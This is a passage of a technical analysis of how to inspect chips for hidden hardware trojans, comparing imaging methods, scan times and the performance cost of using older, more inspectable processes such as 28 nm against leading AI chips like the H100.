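Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, repeated the measurement with a much larger detector. They imaged about 1,200 cubic microns in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the earlier detector. Wires 160 nanometres wide were clearly visible, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. An analysis of the data suggested that under two hours of measurement would have been enough. They expect their next experiment to double the resolution.

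This is probably the most useful X-ray result for a verifier interested in simple chips, because 130 nm is the newest process with an open design kit and the resolution suits its wiring. But the sample was far from a working product, since the team had thinned the wiring to six layers and the silicon beneath to 8.6 microns, then coated the back with platinum. The scan also covered only about 25 by 10 microns. Even at two hours per scan, one machine would need about 11 months to image a square millimetre.

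### How long X-rays would take for a whole chip

The time an X-ray scan takes depends on the volume and the size of the resolution elements:

scan time = volume ÷ (resolution³ × elements per second)

Suppose a verifier wants to scan an 814 mm² die to a depth of 4 microns, the same depth as the high-resolution scan of the 16 nm chip. The volume is about 3.3 billion cubic microns, or about 51 million billion elements at 4-nanometre resolution. At 14,000 elements per second, the scan would take about 115,000 years.

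Coarser resolution helps a great deal because of the cube in the formula, and a brighter beam helps too. In a 2021 article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, the Swiss researchers expected an upgrade of their synchrotron to increase the usable beam about 40 times. They thought further changes to the optics and the beamline might bring the total gain to 10,000 times. The table assumes that speed rises in proportion to the beam and that the same number of elements per second is possible at both resolutions.

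| Resolution | At 14,000 elements a second | With 40 times the beam | With 10,000 times the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nanometres | 115,000 years | 2,900 years | 12 years |
| 19 nanometres | 1,100 years | 27 years | 40 days |

The values for 19 nanometres may be too high, because coarser images need less exposure per element. But some leading chips have more than 4 microns of wiring, and the table leaves out the computing. Either way, a complete scan of a leading chip at 4 nanometres is out of reach now and would still be very slow with every planned improvement.

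The 40-fold gain is still a projection. Physics Today reported in 2024 that the Swiss upgrade was due to finish in 2025 and could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. In their 2025 paper, Aidukas and colleagues still describe X-ray methods as too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose to save time by using the fact that chips are built in flat layers, which makes some measurements redundant.

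A coarse scan of the whole chip looks more practical. Levi and Aeppli estimate that with the full 10,000-fold gain they could survey a square centimetre at 250-nanometre resolution in under 30 hours. At that rate, an 814 mm² die would take about ten days. A 64-bit trigger covering eight square microns would be about 11 resolution elements wide, which might be enough to show that there is logic where the layout file has filler, but not what the logic does. The inspector could then scan anything suspicious at high resolution. This method would give sharper images than IRIS does now and partly show the upper wiring, but nobody appears to have tried it against a planted trojan.

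### Metal on the back and stacked dies

Backside power delivery would probably defeat IRIS. The method needs a clear path through the back of the chip to the lowest metal layer, and power wires on the back would reflect the light before it got there. Huang describes the same problem on the front of ordinary chips, where a grid of power wiring hides the logic from a microscope. An inspector might still see through gaps in the grid, but a factory that wanted to hide a circuit could put it under the metal.

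Electron microscopy would still work on chips with backside power, but it would take more work. The Bochum team reached the cells by removing plain silicon. On a chip with backside power, a laboratory would first have to strip several metal layers, and it would also need to check the power wires. X-rays can pass through the extra metal, though the reconstruction would have to separate more layers.

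Stacked dies are also hard to inspect. Infrared light reflects off the metal of the nearest die, so the dies behind it stay hidden. X-rays weaken with every additional layer of silicon, and the 30-micron penetration depth is barely enough for one die. A laboratory with an electron microscope would have to take the stack apart. The verifier could instead inspect each die before assembly, but would then have to make sure that nobody swaps a die afterwards.

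These effects follow from the geometry of each method, and measurements on real chips could be somewhat better or worse. They matter for leading chips, but a designer who wants an inspectable chip can avoid them by using a single die with a bare back.

### Resolution or throughput?

The 4-nanometre X-ray image was of a fragment that researchers had cut out of a chip, so Harack and colleagues' statement that nobody knows how to image a leading chip without destroying it still holds for whole chips. But the X-ray work is evidence against the assumption that a leading chip's features are too small to see.

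Throughput is a far larger obstacle than resolution. The 4-nanometre resolution achieved on a cut sample should be enough even for a "2 nm" process, where a metal pitch of 20 nanometres makes the narrowest wires about 10 nanometres wide. But the same instrument would need thousands of years to image a large die, even after a 40-fold improvement. Resolution is still a problem for laminography, which leaves the chip in one piece. It has reached about 19 nanometres on a 16 nm chip, which would blur together the finest wires on a leading chip. To inspect a leading chip without destroying it, researchers would have to match the cut-sample resolution using laminography and make the imaging enormously faster.

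Levi, who helped develop the technique, said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that after a few upgrades, including a brighter beam, there would be "no real barrier" to reverse-engineering chips non-destructively as a service. The published figures make this believable for small regions or older chips, but not for a complete leading-edge die at full resolution, at least with the improvements his Swiss colleagues have described. Fonseca and colleagues judge that the semiconductor industry still lacks a good way to image chips quickly, non-destructively and in-house at resolutions below 500 nanometres, and the industry has strong commercial reasons to want one.

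Faster X-ray imaging would also create a political problem, because an image detailed enough to expose any trojan is detailed enough to copy the design. Levi and Aeppli found that their images revealed much about how each manufacturer made its chips. States could accept this for a small checking chip whose design they have already published, but they would be far less willing to let a rival scan their best AI processors.

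### The most complex chip each method can check

The table gives the most demanding result for each method and the extrapolated area that one instrument could image in 30 days of continuous work at the speed of that experiment.

| Method | Demonstrated | Condition of the chip afterwards | Area in 30 days (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | All planted changes found among 918,000 cells at 40 nm; half the replaced cells missed at 28 nm | Destroyed | 14 mm² at 40 nm or 19 mm² at 28 nm, one layer |
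| Infrared imaging (IRIS) | Individual cells visible at 130 nm; estimated limit on hidden logic at 22 nm | Unharmed | Hundreds of large dies |
| X-ray ptychography, cut sample | Transistors visible in a 7 nm fragment under 5 microns wide | Destroyed | 0.0006 mm² |
| X-ray laminography | Wiring visible in a 40-micron region at 16 nm | In one piece, probably thinned | 0.015 mm² |
| Laboratory X-rays | Wiring visible in a region of about 25 by 10 microns at 130 nm | Thinned and coated | 0.02 mm² |

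If the chip can be destroyed, the best demonstrated check covers the cells on a 40 nm chip of about one square millimetre. Moving to 28 nm looks like a modest step, since it mainly requires cleaner images. One microscope could then image the cell layer of a 19 mm² chip in a month. At the density of the Bochum chip, that area holds about 29 million cells, enough for a substantial processor. Imaging the wiring as well would take several more microscope-months, and a laboratory would have to show that it can strip each layer evenly across the whole chip.

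If the chip must be usable after inspection, only IRIS is ready for use, and how much it can establish depends on the electrical tests used with it. A 130 nm chip with a bare, polished back is the safest case because the inspector can come close to counting its gates. Verifying a 22 nm chip may be possible if the tests force any trojan to use dozens of extra gates, but no one has yet deliberately tried to defeat that combination.

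X-ray imaging might eventually check all of a small chip without destroying it. If the laminography experiment ran 40 times faster, it would cover about 0.6 mm² a month at 19-nanometre resolution, and more if the burst method also speeds up laminography. That would be enough for a very small security chip made on a 28 nm process, but an 814 mm² die would take more than a century.

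## Measured gains from newer processes and added layers

Judging by the imaging results, the realistic candidates for an inspectable chip are the 28 nm and 130 nm processes, which should be compared with TSMC's 2 nm process. The steps between these processes did not all bring the same gains, because shrinking a transistor has not lowered its operating voltage much since the early 2000s.

### Dennard scaling and its end

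In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens when a designer shrinks every dimension of a transistor and lowers its voltage by the same factor. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, summarise the result: gates become faster and cheaper and use less energy, while the power drawn per unit of area stays the same. If the factor is S, the energy of each switch falls by S³ and the area of each gate by S², as under the rules that Wahby and colleagues use. The clock can also run S times faster. The extra speed and the extra gates then exactly use up the energy saved:

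power per area = (energy per switch × clock speed) ÷ area per gate = (1/S³ × S) ÷ (1/S²) = 1

A typical generation had an S of about 1.4, so designers got twice as many gates, each 40 percent faster, for the same power and heat.

Processors followed this rule for only part of their history. Horowitz and colleagues show that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, then fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micron, until the 130 nm process, and hardly changed after that.

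The obstacle was leakage, the current that passes through a transistor even when its gate is below the threshold, the voltage at which it switches on. Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature, which doesn't shrink with the transistor. By Horowitz and colleagues' figures, each reduction of about 80 millivolts in the threshold makes the transistor leak ten times as much. So engineers had to stop lowering the threshold, and with the threshold fixed, a lower supply voltage makes the chip slower. Under the old rule of 10 volts per micron, a 28 nm chip would run on 0.28 volts. Real ones need about 0.9 volts, and since energy depends on the square of voltage, they use about ten times as much energy.

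Later gains needed new materials and structures. Slides from the Hot Chips conference (2007) date strained silicon, in which a distorted crystal lets current flow more easily, to the 90 nm process in 2003. They date high-k metal gates, whose insulator leaks less, to 45 nm in 2007. *Moore's Law in the innovation era* (Bohr, 2011) also lists copper wires separated by low-capacitance insulators. A designer who goes back to 28 nm can keep all of these, but loses the upright fins and stacked sheets of newer transistors, which came later. Going back to 130 nm also means losing strained silicon, high-k gates and density.

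### What each step since 28 nm delivered

A chip manufacturer usually describes a new process with three figures: how much faster a circuit runs at the same power, how much less power it draws at the same speed, and how many more transistors fit in the same area. The speed and power figures are alternatives, so a designer can have, for example, 15 percent more speed, 30 percent less power, or a smaller gain in each.

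The table gives TSMC's figures. TSMC announced those for the 16, 10 and 7 nm processes, and the density of the 5 nm process, when it introduced them. The speed and power figures for 5 and 3 nm come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*, and those for 2 nm come from a technical paper by TSMC. The 3 nm logic density comes from TSMC, and the 2 nm logic density from Tom's Hardware.

| Step | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Logic density |
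|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 16 nm | +65% | −70% | 2.0 times |
| 16 to 10 nm | +15% | −35% | 2.0 times |
| 10 to 7 nm | +20% | −40% | 1.6 times |
| 7 to 5 nm | +15% | −30% | 1.8 times |
| 5 to 3 nm (N3E) | +18% | −34% | 1.6 times |
| 3 (N3E) to 2 nm (N2) | +15% | −30% | 1.2 times |

The step from 28 to 16 nm, when TSMC replaced flat transistors with fins, brought by far the largest saving in power. Density gains have slowed the most, from a doubling in each of the first two steps to a rise of only a fifth in the last.

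These figures are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, and the manufacturer chooses the comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), TSMC's next full process uses 23 percent less power than an improved 2 nm process if both use TSMC's optimised cell libraries. Compared with the same 2 nm process without those libraries, it is 50 percent more energy-efficient, so it uses a third less energy. The figures vary even for a single comparison. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) gives N2's power saving as 24 to 35 percent.

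### What a 28 nm chip gives up

Multiplying the steps gives the total gain since 28 nm. For power at the same speed:

1 ÷ (0.30 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.66 × 0.70) ≈ 26

and for logic density:

2.0 × 2.0 × 1.6 × 1.8 × 1.6 × 1.2 ≈ 22

Errors compound over six steps. The first product would be 16 if every power saving in the table were five percentage points too high, and 47 if every one were five points too low.

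A more serious problem is that the factor of 26 applies to a 2 nm chip held to the clock speed of a 28 nm chip, because each saving assumes that the new circuit runs no faster than the old one. Few owners of expensive leading-edge chips would run them so slowly. If they take the whole gain as speed instead, the chip runs about 3.6 times faster at the same power (1.65 × 1.15 × 1.20 × 1.15 × 1.18 × 1.15), so each operation uses about 3.6 times less energy. The saving in energy per operation is therefore between 3.6-fold and 26-fold, depending on how fast the 2 nm chip runs.

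Making a fast gate slightly faster takes a lot of energy. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a small gain in speed for a simple 90 nm gate takes about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. A designer who wants a fast chip therefore gives up much of the energy saving.

A rough check is possible because switching energy is proportional to capacitance times the square of the supply voltage. The finest wires have a pitch of 100 nanometres on a 28 nm process and about 20 on a "2 nm" process. If capacitance fell in proportion, it is now a fifth of what it was. The supply voltage has fallen from about 0.9 to about 0.7 volts, which cuts the energy by another factor of 1.65. Together these give a saving of about 8 times, well inside the range. This estimate is crude because the capacitance of a transistor does not follow the pitch of the wires exactly.

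*TSMC Unveils the World’s Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM* (Gianfagna, 2024) reports TSMC's claim that energy efficiency improved more than 140 times between 28 nm and 2 nm. That is more than five times the product of TSMC's own power savings. Multiplying the power gain by the speed gain gives a closer figure, about 94, but counts the same improvement twice. The claim may rest on a different measure of efficiency, or include better circuit design, which a 28 nm chip could share, so it should not be used as the power-limited penalty.

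The density figure of 22 also needs correcting, because it applies only to logic. AI chips also hold a lot of SRAM, fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic, and SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking. Hardwareluxx reports that it became 6 percent denser between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes and 11 percent denser between 3 and 2 nm. Over those two steps, SRAM density rose by a factor of 1.18, while logic density rose by a factor of 1.92. TSMC's "chip density" figures account for this by assuming a chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*, the density of such a chip rose by a factor of 1.3 from 5 to 3 nm, compared with 1.6 for logic alone. A memory-heavy chip therefore loses less by staying on an older process than the logic figures suggest. The next step may reverse this slightly, since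 Hardwareluxx reports a 28 percent gain in SRAM density for A14.

The density and power products imply that a 2 nm chip slowed to the 28 nm clock has 22 times the logic of a 28 nm chip of the same area and draws about 0.84 times the power, close to the constant power density that Dennard scaling predicts. At full speed, the 2 nm chip would do about 79 times the work but draw 22 times the power, and no ordinary cooler could remove that much heat. The area-limited penalty for logic at 28 nm is therefore likely to be nearer 22 than 79.

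### What a 130 nm chip gives up

For the older steps, the voltage history offers a simple estimate. Between 130 and 28 nm, features shrank 4.6 times, and the supply voltage fell from about 1.3 to 0.9 volts, so energy per operation fell by about

(130 ÷ 28) × (1.3 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 10

The square rule predicts a roughly 22-fold increase in density from 130 to 28 nm, but actual layouts may have gained less. The chips that Puschner and colleagues inspected hold about 217,000 cells per square millimetre at 90 nm and 1.53 million at 28 nm, a 7-fold increase where the rule predicts 10-fold. This comparison is loose because the four designs differ, but it suggests that the gain from 130 to 28 nm was closer to 15-fold.

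| Advantage of a 2 nm chip | Over 28 nm | Over 130 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation, 2 nm chip at full speed | 3.6 times | About 35 times |
| Energy per operation, rough physical estimate | 8 times | About 80 times |
| Energy per operation, 2 nm chip slowed to the 28 nm clock | 26 times | About 260 times |
| Logic density | 22 times | 330 to 480 times |

The physical estimates imply that going from 28 nm back to 130 nm loses about as much energy efficiency as going from the newest processes back to 28 nm. Better inspection that let a verifier trust 28 nm chips would improve energy efficiency roughly tenfold over 130 nm, without any change to the chips' design.

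Better design can still offset part of these losses. Horowitz and colleagues compared two decades of commercial processors and found that, after removing the direct effects of the manufacturing process, energy per operation differed by more than a factor of ten. The processors had different purposes and speeds, so a designer who needs a particular result cannot exploit all of that difference.

### How much the wiring layers contribute

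Newer processes have also added layers of metal wiring above the transistors. Intel's processors had six metal layers at 130 nm, seven at 90 nm, eight at 65 nm and nine at 45 nm, and modern ones have more than 15. The added layers may seem to be why chips are hard to inspect, which raises the question of how fast a chip with fewer layers could be.

In modern layouts, the wires on one layer usually all run in the same direction, and those on the next layer run across them. Each layer has a limited number of parallel tracks. When too many connections have to pass through one spot, the software that places the wires (the router) sends some of them on detours or fails to connect the circuit without breaking the factory's spacing rules. The designer then has to spread the cells out. Engineers measure this with utilisation, the share of the available area that logic cells fill:

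area = total area of the cells ÷ utilisation

If a lack of layers forces utilisation down from 86 to 70 percent, the same circuit needs 23 percent more area, and its wires get longer.

Several studies vary the number of layers while keeping the process the same. In *BEOL Stack-Aware Routability Prediction from Placement Using Data Mining Techniques*, Chan, Du and colleagues laid out open-source designs and a small Arm processor with four to eight layers at 28 and 45 nm. They counted a layout as routable if fewer than 50 rule violations remained, few enough for an engineer to fix by hand. The Arm processor, with about 9,300 cells, was routable with five layers at 28 nm when cells filled 79 percent of the area. A set of five image-compression circuits, with 168,000 cells, was routable with only four layers at 45 nm when cells filled 77 percent. The densest layouts they attempted were 90 percent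 full. If extra layers had allowed the Arm processor to reach that density, it would have shrunk by only 12 percent.

Taller cells can also relieve congestion. Chan and colleagues tried an encryption circuit in 459 combinations of clock speed, utilisation, shape and layer count, all with four to six layers. On one 28 nm process, 306 of the layouts were routable, compared with 437 on another process whose cells were 50% taller. The two processes differ in other ways, but taller cells leave more room for wires to reach their terminals. A designer can therefore accept lower density in order to use fewer layers.

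Larger circuits need more layers because they contain more long connections. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Dong and others, based on gate sizes from a 65 nm process, that a circuit needs five layers for up to 5 million gates, eight for 50 million and ten for 100 million, not counting power wiring. This strengthens the case for dividing a large chip into small ones, since each small chip could also have fewer layers. However, the estimate comes from a mathematical model and does not specify the wire spacing on each layer.

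Wire spacing strongly affects how much capacity a layer adds. In *PROBE*, Kahng, Kahng and colleagues (2017) compared 73 combinations of five to eight layers at 28 nm, using wires spaced 100, 150 or 200 nanometres apart. They started from a grid of 5,000 gates that was easy to wire, then swapped neighbouring gates at random until the router failed, using the number of swaps as a measure of capacity. Low layers added more capacity than high ones. Two layers at 100 nanometres added as much as four at 150, and one at 100 added as much as two at 200 placed higher up. Once a chip had six layers with wires 100 or 150 nanometres apart, extra layers did not help.

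Replacing fine layers with coarse ones does not clearly help an inspector. If pixel size scales with wire spacing, four layers at 150 nanometres need about 11 percent fewer pixels than two at 100, but the laboratory has to strip twice as many layers. The exchange with two 200-nanometre layers is better because it halves the number of pixels. Coarser wires would also suit laboratory X-rays, whose resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres is about the width of a wire at 150-nanometre spacing.

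Simulations on a newer process also show little loss from removing wiring layers. *A Tale of Two Sides of Wafer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lays out a small processor core on a hypothetical 5 nm process with stacked transistors and wiring on both faces of the chip. Cutting the wiring from 12 layers to five on each face reduced power efficiency by only 0.68 percent. Utilisation stayed at 86 percent with as few as four layers per face and fell to 70 percent with two. However, five layers per face is still ten in total, and wiring on both faces would make inspection harder. With 12 layers on the front and none on the back, the same type of transistor reached only 76 percent utilisation, because all the wires had to reach the cells from one side.

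Extra layers help where a design is already congested. *Concerted Wire Lifting* (2018) studied a defence in which one factory makes the transistors and lower wires and another adds the upper wires, so that the first factory never sees the whole circuit. Moving connections to the upper layers caused congestion, but raising the total to 12 layers reduced the overhead in power, delay and area. The upper layers have wide wires with low resistance and are relatively cheap to make.

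All of these circuits are far smaller than an AI chip. The largest in Chan and colleagues' tests had about 443,000 cells, while an AI chip has billions of transistors and must also carry far more data over long distances and deliver hundreds of amperes to its circuits. The results support using five or six layers for a small trusted part, with a loss of perhaps 10 or 20 percent in area, but they are much weaker evidence about a large processor.

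Removing the upper layers would not save an inspector much time. In the front-side layers that Lu and colleagues assume, the wire spacing rises from 28 nanometres at the bottom to 720 at the top. If pixel size scales with the spacing, the lowest five of the 13 layers account for about 80 percent of the pixels, so removing the other eight would save only about a fifth of the imaging. The lowest layers take longest to photograph, but a dense chip needs them to connect neighbouring transistors.

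### The gain from power wiring on the back

Back-side power delivery shows how much one added structure can improve a chip. Power wires have resistance, so the voltage drops by the current times the resistance before it reaches the transistors. A chip that draws 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts carries about 1,430 amperes, so a resistance of only ten millionths of an ohm would lower the voltage by 14 millivolts, or 2 percent of the supply. Designers have to raise the voltage to compensate or accept a slower chip. Power wires on the back can be thicker and more direct, which reduces their resistance, and moving them there frees wiring tracks on the front.

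Intel tested back-side power by building a processor core with it on the Intel 4 process and comparing that core with a similar one without it. *Intel PowerVia Technology* reports a 6 percent higher clock speed, over 30 percent less voltage droop and more than 90 percent cell utilisation. AnandTech's *Blue Sky Creek*, named after the test chip, gives 95 percent utilisation in one dense area, but notes that Intel did not publish the matching figure for the ordinary core. The clock speed is therefore the best-measured gain, though the figure again comes from the manufacturer.

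Simulations in *PROBE3.0* (2023) support the claim about wiring space. Among four ways to arrange the power network, one with power wires on the back of the chip was the easiest to route. Much of the benefit came from the regularly spaced cells that carry power through to the front, because they kept the logic from becoming too crowded.

TSMC promises that A16 will be 8–10 percent faster than its improved 2 nm process, or use 15–20 percent less power, with up to 10 percent more density. 李 reports in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* that A16 keeps the gate density of the older process, so most of the gain presumably comes from the power wiring. These figures are still targets, and Sean (2026) wrote in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* in November 2026 that A16 was not yet bringing in revenue.

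A designer who leaves the back of a chip bare for infrared inspection therefore gives up 6–10 percent in speed or a factor of about 1.2 in energy, far less than the factor of about 8 lost by going back to 28 nm. A bare back will also remain a commercial option near the leading edge for some years. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC will not add back-side power to its A14 family until A12, planned for 2029, a year after A14 enters mass production.

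## AI chips made on older processes

A factory's figures for a new process describe transistors and small circuits. The speed of a whole AI chip also depends on its number formats, arithmetic units and memory, which designers were changing while the processes improved. AI chips built on older processes are therefore a better guide to how much performance an inspectable chip would lose.

### Dividing the credit between process and design

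In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), compared the company's 2012 K20X processor with its H100. Peak speed for running neural networks rose about a thousandfold, from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. Dally attributed a factor of 16 to narrower number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to the move from a 28 nm to a 5 nm manufacturing process, and 2 to sparsity, a method of skipping multiplications by zero. By his estimate, the newer process contributed much less than the number formats or the instructions.

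The two largest gains, from simpler number formats and complex instructions, should carry over to an older process, because Dally illustrates them with figures for 45 nm circuits. On that process, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 3.7 for two 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the multiplier is 27 times smaller. Complex instructions save energy because a processor spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction, however much arithmetic it triggers. That is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic when the instruction is a single multiply-and-add of 16-bit numbers, but only 16 percent for a tensor core instruction, which multiplies small blocks of numbers at once. The total energy for a given amount of arithmetic therefore falls about 18-fold.

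Nvidia achieved a gain of this kind with little improvement in the manufacturing process. In Dally's chart, peak speed rose from 21 trillion operations per second for the P100 of 2016 to 125 trillion for the V100 of 2017, which introduced tensor cores. The V100's 12 nm process was only a refinement of the P100's 16 nm one.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for the process is harder to accept. The slides don't derive it, but it is close to 2.6, the product of the speed gains at constant power that TSMC claims for the steps from 28 to 5 nm. Over the same steps, logic also became about 11 times denser. Counting density as well as speed raises the process's factor to about 30 and lowers the factor left for everything else from 400 to about 33. No chip could use the whole factor of 30, because it would draw about 11 times the power, so a fair figure lies between 2.5 and 30.

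No single figure can be right, because the process and the design depended on each other. A tensor core is a dense block of multipliers, and a chip with as many of them as the H100 would not fit on a 28 nm die. SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, says on its blog that the gains from parallel processing in graphics came from adding processing units, which required more transistors. Dally's slides describe parallelism as a source of performance but not of efficiency. Density therefore matters less to an owner who is short of electricity, for whom Dally's low figure may be roughly right, but the figure is much too low for an owner who is short of space.

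A study that counts every extra transistor as a gain from the process comes to almost the opposite conclusion. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), used the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 graphics processors to model how fast a chip should be, given its process, area, clock speed and power. They then divided the real improvement by the modelled one:

return on specialisation = measured gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone

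Between 65 and 16 nm chips, the performance and energy efficiency of graphics processors running video games improved 13- to 16-fold, but better design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times faster per square millimetre between 130 and 16 nm. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7.

Neural networks did better, with the return improving by up to six times within a few years on FPGAs made on 28 and 20 nm processes. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being new and expected the improvement to level off. They also found that the largest design gains come once, when an industry moves from general chips to specialised ones. The designer of an inspectable chip can get this one-time gain on an old process, but should not expect the design to keep improving as fast as AI chips have since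 2012.

The step from the H100 to its successor, the B200, supports this. A later version of Dally's slide, in a presentation hosted by the National Academies, gives the B200 a peak of 20,000 trillion operations per second, five times the H100's. The slide's factor for number formats rises from 16 to 32, because the B200 can use 4-bit numbers, and its factor for process rises from 2.5 to 3. It also adds a factor of 2 for a larger area of silicon. Together these changes account for a 4.8-fold gain, which leaves little to other improvements in design, even though the two processes are closely related. At the same number format and area, the B200's peak is only about a quarter higher than the H100's, although peak arithmetic doesn't include improvements to memory and networking.

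These thousandfold gains also exaggerate how much energy efficiency has improved for a fixed kind of arithmetic. The later slide shows a 5,000-fold gain in speed over 12 years but a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies that power per chip rose about fourfold. The efficiency figure also still mixes 32-bit and 4-bit operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance per watt of whole AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because chips have become more efficient. At that rate, performance per watt would improve about 19-fold in ten years.

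### A 28 nm chip against a 5 nm one

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which entered its data centres in 2015, is the best test of what a 28 nm AI chip can do. It runs neural networks that have already been trained. At its centre is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers. The chip loads a block of the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) into the grid and then streams the input data across it. Each multiplier multiplies the passing number by its own weight and adds the product to a running sum, which moves on to the next multiplier. One read from the chip's internal memory thus serves many multiplications, which saves energy. With 65,536 multipliers, two operations each (a multiplication and an addition) and a clock of 700 million cycles per second, the peak is

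65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) compares Google's TPU with Nvidia's K80, a graphics processor made on the same 28 nm node and used by Google at the same time. Across six applications that represented 95 percent of Google's demand for running neural networks, one TPU die was 13 to 15 times as fast as one K80 die, depending on the averaging method. Performance per watt was 25 to 29 times higher, excluding the host server's power. Since the node was the same, this gap must come almost entirely from the chips' design and the way Google used them. Part of it comes from Google's strict limits on response time, which kept the K80 well below its full speed. Jouppi and colleagues worked for Google, the TPU's maker.

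The table compares the TPU with newer Nvidia chips and with two 12 nm designs from *Defying Moore*. Speeds are for 8-bit numbers without sparsity, and the last two columns show speed divided by rated power and by area.

| | Process | Die area (mm²) | Rated power (watts) | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Per watt | Per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 28 nm | At most 331 | 75 | 92 | 1.2 | At least 0.28 |
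| Galileo G7 (simulated) | 12 nm | 498 | 200 | 628 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Galileo G5 (simulated) | 12 nm | 830 | 350 | 1,180 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| A100, 250-watt version | 7 nm | About 830 | 250 | 624 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| H100, 350-watt version | 5 nm | 814 | 350 | 1,513 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| H100, 700-watt version | 5 nm | 814 | 700 | 2,000 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The 700-watt H100 has about 22 times the TPU's peak speed and uses 9 times the power, so k is about 2.3 for equal power. Against the more efficient 350-watt version, k is 3.5. For equal area, k is at most 9. These penalties are small for a gap of seven years and several process generations. TSMC's figures for 28 to 5 nm imply that energy per operation fell by a factor of 2.6 if designers used the whole gain to raise the clock speed, and by a factor of 12 if they left the clock speed unchanged. The H100's clock is at least twice as fast as the TPU's, so a result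 near the lower end of that range is plausible.

The comparison with the H100 favours the TPU, however, because the TPU is more specialised. The H100 can train models and handles several number formats, while the TPU does little besides 8-bit integer arithmetic and runs at a quarter of its speed with 16-bit numbers. A chip as specialised as the TPU but made on a 5 nm process would be much more efficient than an H100. Dally's slides describe a tiny 5 nm research chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, but with 4-bit numbers, half of them zero, and at a very low voltage. The ratio of 2.3 is therefore the penalty for replacing a flexible leading-edge chip with a specialised older one. A state that would use a specialised chip in either case would lose more than this by choosing the older process.

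The Galileo designs support the same reading, but with less certainty because nobody has built them. Their speeds come from a performance model, and their power and area come from published estimates for components, scaled to 12 nm. Die size also limits the approach. A 12 nm chip that matched the H100's arithmetic capacity would be too large for a factory to print as one die, so *Defying Moore* gives its larger design about 78 percent of that capacity. In the simulations, this design was still faster than the H100 on average, but it was slower at training BERT, a language model, because the H100 could convert numbers to an 8-bit floating-point format.

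### Memory bandwidth

The TPU's peak arithmetic rate is a poor guide to its real speed. It averaged 21 trillion operations per second across the six applications, less than a quarter of its peak, and reached only 2.8 trillion on one of them. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six. To stay busy, the TPU had to perform about 2,700 operations for every byte of weights it fetched, and few networks needed that many.

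The TPU's memory was slow even for its time, at 34 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 for a K80 die. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU with the K80's type of memory, GDDR5, which gave it more than five times the bandwidth. Averaged across applications and weighted by how much Google used each one, the modelled chip was 3.9 times as fast as the original, or 3.2 times after allowing for communication with the host server. A faster clock without faster memory made almost no difference. The memory change would have increased the die's size by about 10 percent and added about 10 watts per chip.

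| | First TPU | TPU with GDDR5 (modelled) | H100, 700-watt version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 34 | About 180 | 3,400 |
| Operations per byte needed for peak speed | 2,700 | 500 | 590 |
| Bandwidth per watt (gigabytes per second) | 0.45 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

The H100 has 100 times the memory bandwidth of the first TPU, and about 11 times as much per watt. So k at equal power is 2.3 for a task limited by arithmetic and 11 for one limited by memory bandwidth. Matching one H100's arithmetic speed would take 22 TPUs drawing about 1,600 watts, and matching its bandwidth would take 100 TPUs drawing 7,500 watts.

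Large language models often fall into the second category. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights the model uses from its memory. The chip can process many users' requests as a batch so that they share one read, but a larger batch makes each user wait longer. Training and processing a prompt involve much more arithmetic per byte read, so an old chip's slow memory would be less of a handicap there.

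Most of this bandwidth penalty has little to do with the process used to make the processor. With GDDR5, the 28 nm TPU would have needed about as many operations per byte as an H100, and the gap in bandwidth per watt would have shrunk from 11 times to a little over 2 times. *Defying Moore* points out that interfaces for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in leading AI chips, exist even at 16 nm.

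*Defying Moore* builds this point into an estimate of what a better process is worth. It divides a program's running time into the shares that arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays limit, and speeds up each by its own factor:

speedup = 1 ÷ (memory share ÷ memory speedup + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speedup + delay share ÷ delay speedup)

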